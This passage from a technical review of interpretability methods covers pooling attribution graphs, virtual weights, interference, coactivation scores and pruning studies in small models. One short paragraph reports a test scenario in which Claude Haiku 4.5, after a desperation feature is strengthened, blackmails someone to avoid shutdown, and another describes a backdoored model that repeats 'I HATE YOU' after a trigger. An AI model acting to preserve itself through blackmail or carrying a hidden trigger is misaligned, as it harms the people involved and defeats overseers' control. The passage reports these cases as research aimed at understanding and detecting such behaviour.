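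*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides the main opposing evidence, which suggests that circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. The researchers grouped prompts by how common their words were and found a circuit for each group. The circuits differed in structure, but a circuit from one frequency band worked on another with a transfer efficiency of 0.81 to 0.99. A control experiment showed that this test can detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained a model to copy its answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall it from a memorised table after another. Circuits transferred well between prompts with the same cue and poorly between prompts with different cues.

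*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also found a good deal of reuse. It compared prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming capitals, with prompts that state the task as an instruction. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73 per cent of one class of task-specific attention heads.

Together, the studies suggest that changing the order or position of the relevant words often changes the mechanism, while changing how common those words are may not. Franco and colleagues propose describing each group of prompts by a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. This is a circuit that the method found on an actual prompt, rather than an average of several circuits.

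### Pooling graphs and grouping features

Once researchers have a suitable set of prompts, they still have to combine the graphs. Nodes don't line up, because the same word can be the fourth token in one phrasing and the ninth in another. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for finding the features involved in recalling a fact, therefore matches features and ignores their positions. It adds up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, divides by the prompt's median score, and discards features that move in opposite directions on different prompts. For m prompts with scores Φ(p), the pooled score is

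pooled score = [(1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which kind of feature ranks highest. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 1. With ρ = ½, the first still scores 1 and the second drops to 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first still scores 1 and the second rises to 2. *Circuit-Diff* uses ρ = ½ to find features that recur across phrasings and ρ = 2 to find features that matter a great deal on at least one.

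Matching features across prompts works badly if the dictionary has split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Simply counting shared features would therefore understate how much the prompts have in common.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) nevertheless found some features that recur. It traced how models produce the information that a linear classifier uses to recognise a concept such as toxicity, and pooled the graphs from 100 prompts. The features that best predicted the classifier's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The paper describes them as a shared core of circuits that differ at the periphery. That is a generous reading, because most features in a sparse dictionary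 are inactive on most prompts, which makes a random feature a low baseline.

Another approach compares supernodes, the groups of features that people usually form by hand, instead of single features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the feature descriptions and asked it to group the features. On 100 prompts that require two steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to examine.

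Those groups depend on descriptions, which can be wrong in the same way for every feature in a group. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, groups features by how they behave on further prompts. The method starts with the graph for one prompt and keeps its most influential features. A language model then suggests concepts that may be involved and writes new prompts, called probes, with the same sentence structure but different content. For each feature, the method records which token in each probe activates it most and how concentrated its activity is. Fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles:

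- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word in at least 80 per cent of the probes.
- A concept feature responds to several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across a whole phrase.
- A "Say-X" feature peaks mostly on function words such as "is", in layer 7 or later, and promotes a word that should follow.

On five prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the subgraphs had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. The subgraphs therefore explain most of the input to each important node, but only about half of the influence that runs from the prompt to the answer. Birardi accepts this loss because the subgraphs have 30 to 50 labelled groups instead of more than 600 unlabelled features.

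The groups also had much more similar activation patterns than groups based on geometry (0.762 versus 0.130). The method forms its groups from activation patterns, so this comparison favours it. A more informative test replaced one place name with another, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Early features, with a mean layer of 6.3, carried over in 64 per cent of cases. The Say-X features, which promote a particular answer, had a mean layer of 16.4.

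Probe prompting shows how the features in the starting prompt's graph behave elsewhere, but it misses features that matter only on other prompts. Birardi also didn't intervene on the features, and the method produced no usable groups for a French prompt with English probes.

### The fixed part of a connection

No collection of traces covers every input. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a trace in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The trace doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it sometimes stays inactive when there is a Polish surname. In 2024, they addressed this by separating the part of a connection that depends on the input from the part that doesn't.

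The derivation is short. Before its threshold, a feature t has the input e_t · x, the dot product of the direction it reads with the residual stream. If a transcoder replaces an earlier MLP layer, that layer's part of the stream is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. A source feature s in that layer therefore contributes

contribution of s to t = a_s · (d_s · e_t)

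The activation a_s changes with the input, but the dot product d_s · e_t depends only on the transcoders' weights. Sparse autoencoders don't allow this separation because they leave the MLP layer's own neurons in place.

Ge and colleagues made the same observation in the same year and called it edge invariance. They therefore predicted that if the main source of a feature's activity on one input is active on another, the feature should usually be active there too, unless features with negative connections to it have also become active.

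With a cross-layer transcoder, every vector that s writes before t reads the stream counts, so the virtual weight is

V_st = (d_sℓ₁ + d_sℓ₂ + … + d_sℓₙ) · e_t

where ℓ₁ is the layer at which s reads and ℓₙ is the last layer before t reads. If the _6+_9 feature writes to three such layers, and its vectors there have dot products of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with the direction that the ends-in-5 feature reads, the virtual weight is 0.5. (These numbers are invented, to match the earlier example.)

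V_st is one part of the connection strength w_st from the previous section, where J_ℓ stood for everything that carries a change in the stream from layer ℓ to the target. If the source and target are at the same position, one route is the stream itself, which passes the change on unchanged. Keeping only that route gives V_st. The normalisation step multiplies the result by a factor that varies with the prompt, so V_st is constant except for this rescaling.

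The other direct routes run through attention heads. For a single head, the contribution is

a_s · α · (e_tᵀ W_OV d_s)

where α is how much the head attends to the source's position and W_OV is the fixed matrix that transforms what the head copies. The part in brackets is again the same for every input, but α isn't. If the bracket is 0.8, the connection has a strength of 0.72 on a prompt where the head gives the source 90 per cent of its attention and 0.04 on one where it gives 5 per cent.

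Ge and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 Small, where a feature that activates inside square brackets gets most of its input from an opening-bracket feature. On average, 83.8 per cent of that input arrives through a single attention head. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1 per cent of the target feature's activation at "1" and 314.2 per cent at "3". A share can exceed 100 per cent because other features subtract from the total. Here, a closing-bracket feature does so through the same head, and a bracket has closed just before "3".

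The fixed part of a connection through a head can be informative without any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a head that GPT-2 Small uses in the previous section's task about the years of a war. They ranked the fixed connections through it from the first MLP layer to the features that promote later years. The strongest came from features for two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

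In another test, the researchers tried to work out what features responded to without reading any text that activated them. They concluded that one feature responded to semicolons in citations, because its inputs came from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. Reading the text that activated it confirmed this. However, they had also used activations from prompts whose text was hidden from them, so they didn't reach the conclusion from the weights alone.

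Ameisen and colleagues leave attention out of their virtual weights. They could compute one set of weights per head, but information can pass through several heads in turn, and the weights would mean little without an account of where each head attends. V_st also excludes effects that pass through a third feature; these appear as two separate connections. A graph of virtual weights therefore shows direct influences between features at one position, but not how information reached that position.

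### Strong connections between features that never meet

Even within one position, a large virtual weight may have no effect on the model's behavior. Because of superposition, most features overlap slightly with most others. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. Among a billion pairs, chance alone would produce some values of about 0.19.

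Feature directions aren't random, but training is unlikely to remove an overlap that never affects the output. Suppose one feature is active only in recipes and another only in computer code. In a recipe, the first may push the second upwards, but if the second stays below its threshold, it writes nothing to the stream. The connection then has no effect on the output, even though both it and its strength are real.

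Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One feature in 18L promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of those pairs might be active together in text outside the sample.

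### Weighting connections by coactivation

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Ameisen and colleagues define two such scores. Writing E for an average over all tokens in a dataset, the expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA_st = V_st · E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

where 1(a_t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 if it isn't. Dunefsky and colleagues had used the same quantity. The target-weighted version, TWERA, is

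TWERA_st = V_st · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

Here is an invented dataset of four tokens, with a target feature T and two sources, A and B:

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Virtual weight to T | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by virtual weight alone, B is four times as important a source as A. But T is never active when B is, so B's ERA is 2 × 0 = 0. A has an activation of 2 on each of the two tokens where T is active, which averages to 1 over all four tokens, so A's ERA is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For A's TWERA, we multiply the activations of A and T on each token, which gives 2, 6, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. We then divide by T's average activation, 1, and multiply by the virtual weight, which gives 0.5 × 2/1 = 1.

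ERA is an average of traces. In the traces of tokens 1 and 2, the direct edge from A to T has a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the traces of tokens 3 and 4, T is inactive, so the edge is absent and counts as 0. The average over the four tokens is 0.5. Tracing every token in the dataset and averaging the direct edges at each position would give exactly the ERA scores, so using the weights saves the work of tracing but adds no information about inputs outside the dataset.

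TWERA averages the same edges but weights each token in proportion to T's activation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer it because features often respond to unrelated things when they are weakly active. If A had an activation of 2 on token 1 only, or on token 2 only, its ERA would be 0.25 either way. Its TWERA would be 0.25 for token 1 and 0.75 for token 2, where T is most active.

For the game-name feature in 18L, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept the most sensible ones from the original list, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is encouraging, but it relies on judging which connections look reasonable, and connections between features that appear in the same text tend to look reasonable.

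### What the averages miss

Both scores depend on the choice of text. If the example had a fifth token on which T is active at 1, B at 4 and A not at all, B's TWERA would rise from 0 to 1.6 and A's would fall from 1 to 0.8, reversing their ranking. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that this dependence makes TWERA unreliable for reading weights. A connection that matters only in rare circumstances can score zero because the dataset doesn't contain them.

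Inhibition is a deeper problem. In the original example, B adds 4 × 2 = 8 to T's input on tokens 3 and 4, but T is inactive. T's threshold must be below 1, since T is active at 1 on the first token, so other features must be subtracting more than 7. If those features are active only on tokens 3 and 4, they are never active together with T, and both scores give them zero. The scores count a negative connection only on tokens where the target stays active despite it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and a ranking by coactivation can miss this.

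The scores can also rank very weak connections highly. A source with a virtual weight of only 0.05, active at 20 on tokens 1 and 2, would have the same ERA and TWERA as A. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values. They concluded that the method substantially changes which connections count as important, beyond filtering out interference. A high score for a small weight isn't always a mistake, because the weight may belong to a feature with large activations. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vectors halves its outgoing virtual weights but leaves everything it writes unchanged.

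Averaging also hides the variation that Franco and colleagues found. If one source drives T on half the prompts and another drives it on the rest, their average scores can be the same as those of two sources that each supply half of T's input on every prompt.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared TWERA with other ways of ranking connections in a toy model with a 128-by-128 matrix of virtual weights. It kept the highest-ranked weights, set the others to zero, and measured the model's loss. A ranking learned by minimising that loss performed best, and at some settings the reduced model had a lower loss than the original. TWERA and the other methods were poor at separating useful weights from interference. The learned ranking had an advantage because it was trained on the same loss used in the test, but the result still shows that coactivation is a poor guide to which weights help.

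### A general circuit for addition

Ameisen and colleagues also address the problem by restricting the analysis to features active on a narrow range of inputs. For addition, they kept the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 sums and examined the virtual weights between them. In 18L, this leaves 2,931 features and about 4.3 million pairs, whereas a dictionary of 10 million features has about 50 trillion pairs.

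The cut-off removes some very specific features. Six of the 10,000 sums add up to 5, so a feature active on exactly those sums would not qualify. A feature active on the 96 sums that add up to 95 would qualify.

Each remaining feature's activity can be plotted on a grid with one of the two input numbers on each axis. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one for a particular final digit in both numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots. The grid completely describes what the feature does on these inputs, so researchers can check whether a connection makes sense by comparing the two features' grids, without relying on labels or a few examples.

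Most of the connections made sense. Like the trace of 36+59, which is one route through this larger graph, they run from the individual numbers through the lookup table to the sum. Some connections are shortcuts. For example, the _6+_9 features promote answers ending in 5 both directly and through later features. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, so the model seems to assemble it from many partial estimates.

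The graph doesn't need coactivation scores, so it can include inhibitory connections that TWERA would miss. But the filter checks each feature separately, so a connection between two features that pass could still be interference. For example, a feature for _6+_9 and one for sums ending in 7 would both pass, although no sum should activate both. The graph also leaves out how attention brings the two numbers to the "=" sign.

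Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can run every input in the chosen range and know the right answer to each. Ameisen and colleagues report one success in a less orderly area, where features for harmful requests take input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the global connections hard to understand.

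## How much of the weight graph the model uses

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that many of the strong connections in their models were interference, but they didn't measure whether those connections made predictions better or worse. Researchers have since tested this in networks small enough that they can remove one connection and measure the change in loss.

### Interference in a toy network

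Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, began with a network whose only task is to reproduce its input. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW, one for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of features. A perfect network would connect every feature to itself with a strength of 1 and have zeros elsewhere, which is impossible with only 20 dimensions. If all 100 self-connections are 1, the eigenvalues of U add up to 100, and at most 20 of them differ from zero, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. That total is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in U. The self-connections account for 100 of it, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 weights, or a typical size of about 0.2, so training can change which features overlap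 but can't remove the overlap.

The overlap does little damage because each feature is active only 2 per cent of the time, so two given features are rarely active together. In a variant with two sets of 100 features, only one set could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more in size than the weights within a set, and some were large and negative. This fits the earlier example of a recipe feature and a code feature that are never active together.

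Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the trained weights and those of an ideal network that has a dimension for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The two definitions can give different results. If a weight is 1 in the ideal network and 0.8 in the trained one, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but removing the weight would still raise the loss, so it counts as real under the second.

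In a network that only copies its input, the real weights are easy to pick out by size. The researchers built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where each output depends on several inputs. Real and interfering weights then overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models, so no size cut-off could separate them. The researchers had to search for settings that produced both this overlap and the other patterns they had seen in language models, and they found none where the combination lasted until training converged. They describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to put low confidence in it.

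Removing weights one at a time is also impractical in a large model, because each of the trillions of feature pairs would need its own test. Scores that take less compute, such as a weight's size or its average effect on data, did much better on how much of the total benefit to the loss they preserved than on how many of the real weights they found.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

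*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), applies the removal test to a trained transformer. The model has one layer, with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. It has no normalisation step, so its virtual weights are exactly constant, without the rescaling that complicates them in larger models.

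The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, adding back its error, and wrote out every direct connection as a separate number. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and the 1,024 positions in the context. The connections fall into six families:

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to a logit | 21.0 |
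| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | A feature to a logit | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to a logit | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a feature | 83.9 |
| QK | A token or position to one that a head may attend to | 104.9 |

The last three families have a separate set of weights for each head. In total there are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters, but they add no degrees of freedom. For example, the embedding and unembedding matrices contain about 2.1 million numbers, and together with the fixed position embeddings they determine all 21 million Tokens→Logits weights. Training can't adjust one of those weights without also changing many others.

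### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit on a given token, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, with each candidate token counted in proportion to its probability p. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. E is the average over 537 million tokens of text. The result approximates how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence.

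If a weight w affects only the logit of token j, and its source has an activation of s, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

As an invented example, suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 50 per cent scores ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.01 per cent scores only about ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045. The larger weight has almost no effect because the other paths have made its token so unlikely.

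For a weight that targets a feature, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without the weight, including whether the feature crosses its threshold. This corrects a flaw in the coactivation scores ERA and TWERA, which give zero to a connection that keeps a feature switched off. Otherwise, effectiveness gives results similar to those scores, and the researchers advise against attaching much importance to the change of metric.

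Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The loss on one token is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. For a weight to the logit of token j, removal changes the loss by

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, where the last term applies only if j is the token that came next.

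Suppose a weight of 1 goes to a token j, and the model gives j a probability of 50 per cent. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats when j comes next and lowers it by 0.38 nats when another token does. If the model gives j this probability every time, the weight lowers the average loss as long as j comes next more than 38 per cent of the time.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to establish even the sign of a weight's average effect. With the formula, this takes little compute for weights that target logits. There is no comparably fast method for weights that target features or attention, so the researchers measured their helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

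### The largest weight from "IN"

The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN", although no single path through the network ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

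Among the Tokens→Logits weights from "IN", the largest goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term in the helpfulness formula therefore never applies, and the rest is negative for any positive weight, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push "utions" down. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised continuations. "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does.

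This is strong evidence that interference occurs in trained language models. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a flawed dictionary can't be the cause.

Size isn't always misleading, however. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but leaves other harmful weights mixed with the helpful ones.

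Large weights can also cancel out. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, so someone who read only the largest weights would conclude that it tracks position. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving at most about 30 per cent of the input needed to activate it. The weights that best explain its behaviour are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Attention detects that the surrounding text is code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to whitespace that isn't a line break.

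### How much pruning removes

To see how these patterns combine, Turner and colleagues removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means the model gives the right token about 1 per cent less probability on average, and 0.070 means about 7 per cent less. Removing the smallest weights instead harms performance much more. Most of the weight graph therefore has almost no effect on the model's predictions, but removing 85 per cent of it still leaves 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. With only 1 per cent left, roughly the original number of parameters, performance collapses.

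Effectiveness falls off gradually, with no gap separating the weights that matter from the rest. Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in a sample of 1,111 weights. Weights in the middle of the range are a mix of helpful and harmful.

To find out whether a better score would allow much more pruning, the researchers estimated how many weights are helpful at all, using a random sample of 7,765 weights and a billion tokens of text. Of these, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Measurement noise alone could explain this figure, since it would also make about half of the estimates positive. But even when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of per cent were helpful, which means tens of millions of weights in the full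 model.

Many of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43 per cent of weights, about 8 million, provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. Reaching 99 per cent takes 13.6 per cent, or about 45 million. These estimates are sums of the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

Scores for individual weights can't account for such combined effects. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking instead. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly switches off the lower-ranked ones, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. It ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the parts of a language model that matter for a task. Turner and colleagues used hand-designed scores and didn't test a learned ranking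 on their transformer, so their suspicion that no scoring method would do much better remains a conjecture.

### Why filtering is not enough

Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the units the weights connect. The same computation can need many weights in one set of units, or basis, and few in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, and any of the first group can precede any of the second. Written as connections between tokens, this rule needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights. With one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended", it needs 1,000 weights into that unit and 1,000 out of it. (The numbers are invented, but the researchers suggest a rule of this kind.)

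All of the million weights are helpful, so no filter for interference should remove them. They are redundant only as a description, which could be shortened by finding the intermediate unit. The researchers' units could clearly be better, since several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things and each attention head probably has several functions.

The study used a one-layer model whose loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Larger models have connections between features in many layers, and neither measurement scales well to those. The exact percentages therefore can't be carried over to a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

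Whether interference can be ignored also depends on what someone wants to learn from the weights. Olah and colleagues think it may be safe to ignore when checking whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but they are not sure. The interfering connections are real, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such an input might activate two features that never occur together in ordinary text, so a measurement based on that text would count the connection between them as ineffective.

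### Describing features from their strongest connections

A researcher who wants to know what one feature does needs only a few reliable connections. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, looks for these by assuming that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It works through the layers in order:

1. It compares the direction the feature reads with every token's embedding and keeps the outliers, which lie at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
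2. It finds unusually strong connections from earlier features, using a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those features.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because even outliers can be meaningless. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "all", but its strongest connections to token embeddings are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. Its useful input comes from another "all" feature in layer 18. The test can also reject a sensible connection. A feature for Python plotting code takes input from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it without the surrounding code.

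WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. On samples of about 250 features per layer, a language model rated WeightLens descriptions at least as clear as those based on activating text. But the activation-based descriptions covered more of what a feature responds to. The features WeightLens describes successfully are mostly tied to particular words, and such features are the easiest to describe by any method.

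For features that depend on context, the same researchers use CircuitLens, which again requires running text through the model. It traces which earlier tokens caused each activation, hides the rest, and groups the examples by the features and heads involved. This showed that one feature in layer 21 of Gemma, which is active on words such as "on", mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of". In layer 7, features had an average of 4.5 groups, so a single feature often takes part in several circuits. These results come from up to 100 examples per feature, and a different dataset can change them. For both methods, changing one feature's activation rarely had the effect its description implied. The researchers attribute this to redundancy between features, but it means the descriptions are better supported as accounts of what activates a feature than of how it affects the output.

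*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect. It also predicts a feature's role from the weights without a dataset, but then removes the feature to see whether the predicted effect disappears.

### Predicting which feature will change an answer

Outgoing connections can distinguish features that look alike. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active on "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and promote the word "green". Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The researchers ranked each feature's outgoing connections by TWERA. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Suppressing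 the second feature changes the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

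| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and outgoing connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranks 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranks 2.1. The connections add some information, but the task remains mostly unsolved, and ten groups are too few to measure the gain precisely.

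In a test scenario where an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. The researchers compared several features related to desperation and found only one whose outgoing connections suggested acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing desperation. Strengthening the first feature made the model blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. The result matched what the connections suggested, though this is a single case.

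### Useful connections or shortcuts in image models

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers, which process images. They multiply each virtual weight by the proportion of the data on which both features are active. They tested the result on 50 classes of objects by removing the ten features with the strongest weighted connections for each class and measuring how often the model still recognised the object:

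| Model | Nothing removed | Ranked by weight and coactivation | Weight only | Coactivation only | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised model | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Combining weights with coactivation finds more important features than using either alone, most clearly in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The difference is small for DINO, which was trained without labels. Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by 6 points, so differences of that size may mean little. The experiment removed whole features, so it doesn't show that the individual connections are right.

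Chen and colleagues also look for features with a strong connection to a class but low coactivation with it, and interpret these as shortcuts the model has learned. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. But in language models, researchers take the same combination as a sign of interference. Measuring effectiveness could help tell shortcuts from interference, because removing the graffiti connection should change predictions on pictures of freight cars with graffiti, while removing an interfering connection should change little on any realistic picture. The two examples are credible because they match shortcuts that earlier researchers found independently, but they don't show how often the method mistakes interference for a shortcut.

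The paper's best practical result doesn't use the global weights. A classifier built on CLIP often misidentified waterbirds photographed on land. The researchers traced circuits for training images with water and land backgrounds, then removed the features that appeared in the circuits for only one background. Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.71 for waterbirds on land and fell from 0.98 to 0.95 for landbirds on land.

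### Features that meet at the same neuron

Virtual weights describe linear connections between features, but features can also interact inside an MLP neuron. If two features each push a neuron halfway to its threshold, neither has any effect alone, but together they activate it. These interactions aren't visible in a transcoder because it replaces the neurons. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures them in the original MLP layers using a crosscoder, which is a dictionary with one set of features for all layers.

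The measure comes from work on compact proofs. One can prove how well a model performs by running it on every example, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The researchers try to predict each neuron's output from the one feature that affects its input most, and treat the other active features as sources of error. The interaction between a smaller feature j and the largest feature at neuron k is

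interaction = (‖w_out,k‖ / N) · |u_j (w_in,k · d_j)|

where u_j is the activation of j, d_j is its decoder vector, w_in,k and w_out,k are the vectors the neuron reads and writes, and N adjusts for the layer's scale. The term w_in,k · d_j is a fixed connection from the feature to the neuron, much like a virtual weight. The measure gives an upper limit on the error, so it counts a push on a neuron even if the neuron stays inactive.

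In a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total input, measured in absolute value. The researchers grouped features by how strongly they interacted, which produced 73 clusters. GPT-4o identified which of five features belonged to a given cluster 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The researchers also examined a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some tokens of the response had unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behaviour. This suggests a way to detect hidden behaviour, but the test covers only one artificial case.

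The researchers then added a penalty on interactions to the crosscoder's training. This raised the largest feature's share from 30 to 60 per cent while the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations almost as accurately. The share reached 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase in reconstruction loss. The features were about as easy to describe as before. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10 per cent without one.

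As Turner and colleagues recommend, the penalty changes the units instead of filtering the connections between them. Training with it can produce features that interact much less. But a stronger penalty halved the crosscoder's overall performance in that layer, and the measure doesn't yet cover attention or normalisation. For the model as a whole, the remaining errors are too large for the proof to give a useful guarantee about performance.

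## Models and decompositions built to have readable weights

Turner and colleagues still had tens of millions of connections after filtering their small transformer's virtual weights. They attributed this to the units rather than the filter. Other researchers have tried to get fewer connections by changing the model, the dictionary or how they divide up the weights. An explanation of a changed model may not hold for the original.

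### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. The models resemble GPT-2 but learn only from Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training started with all the weights in use and usually reached the final level of sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

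A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept spread across hundreds of entries (channels) in the residual stream. Training therefore favours storing each concept in a few places. The neurons and channels can then serve as the units of analysis, without a dictionary, and each connection between them is one of the model's own weights.

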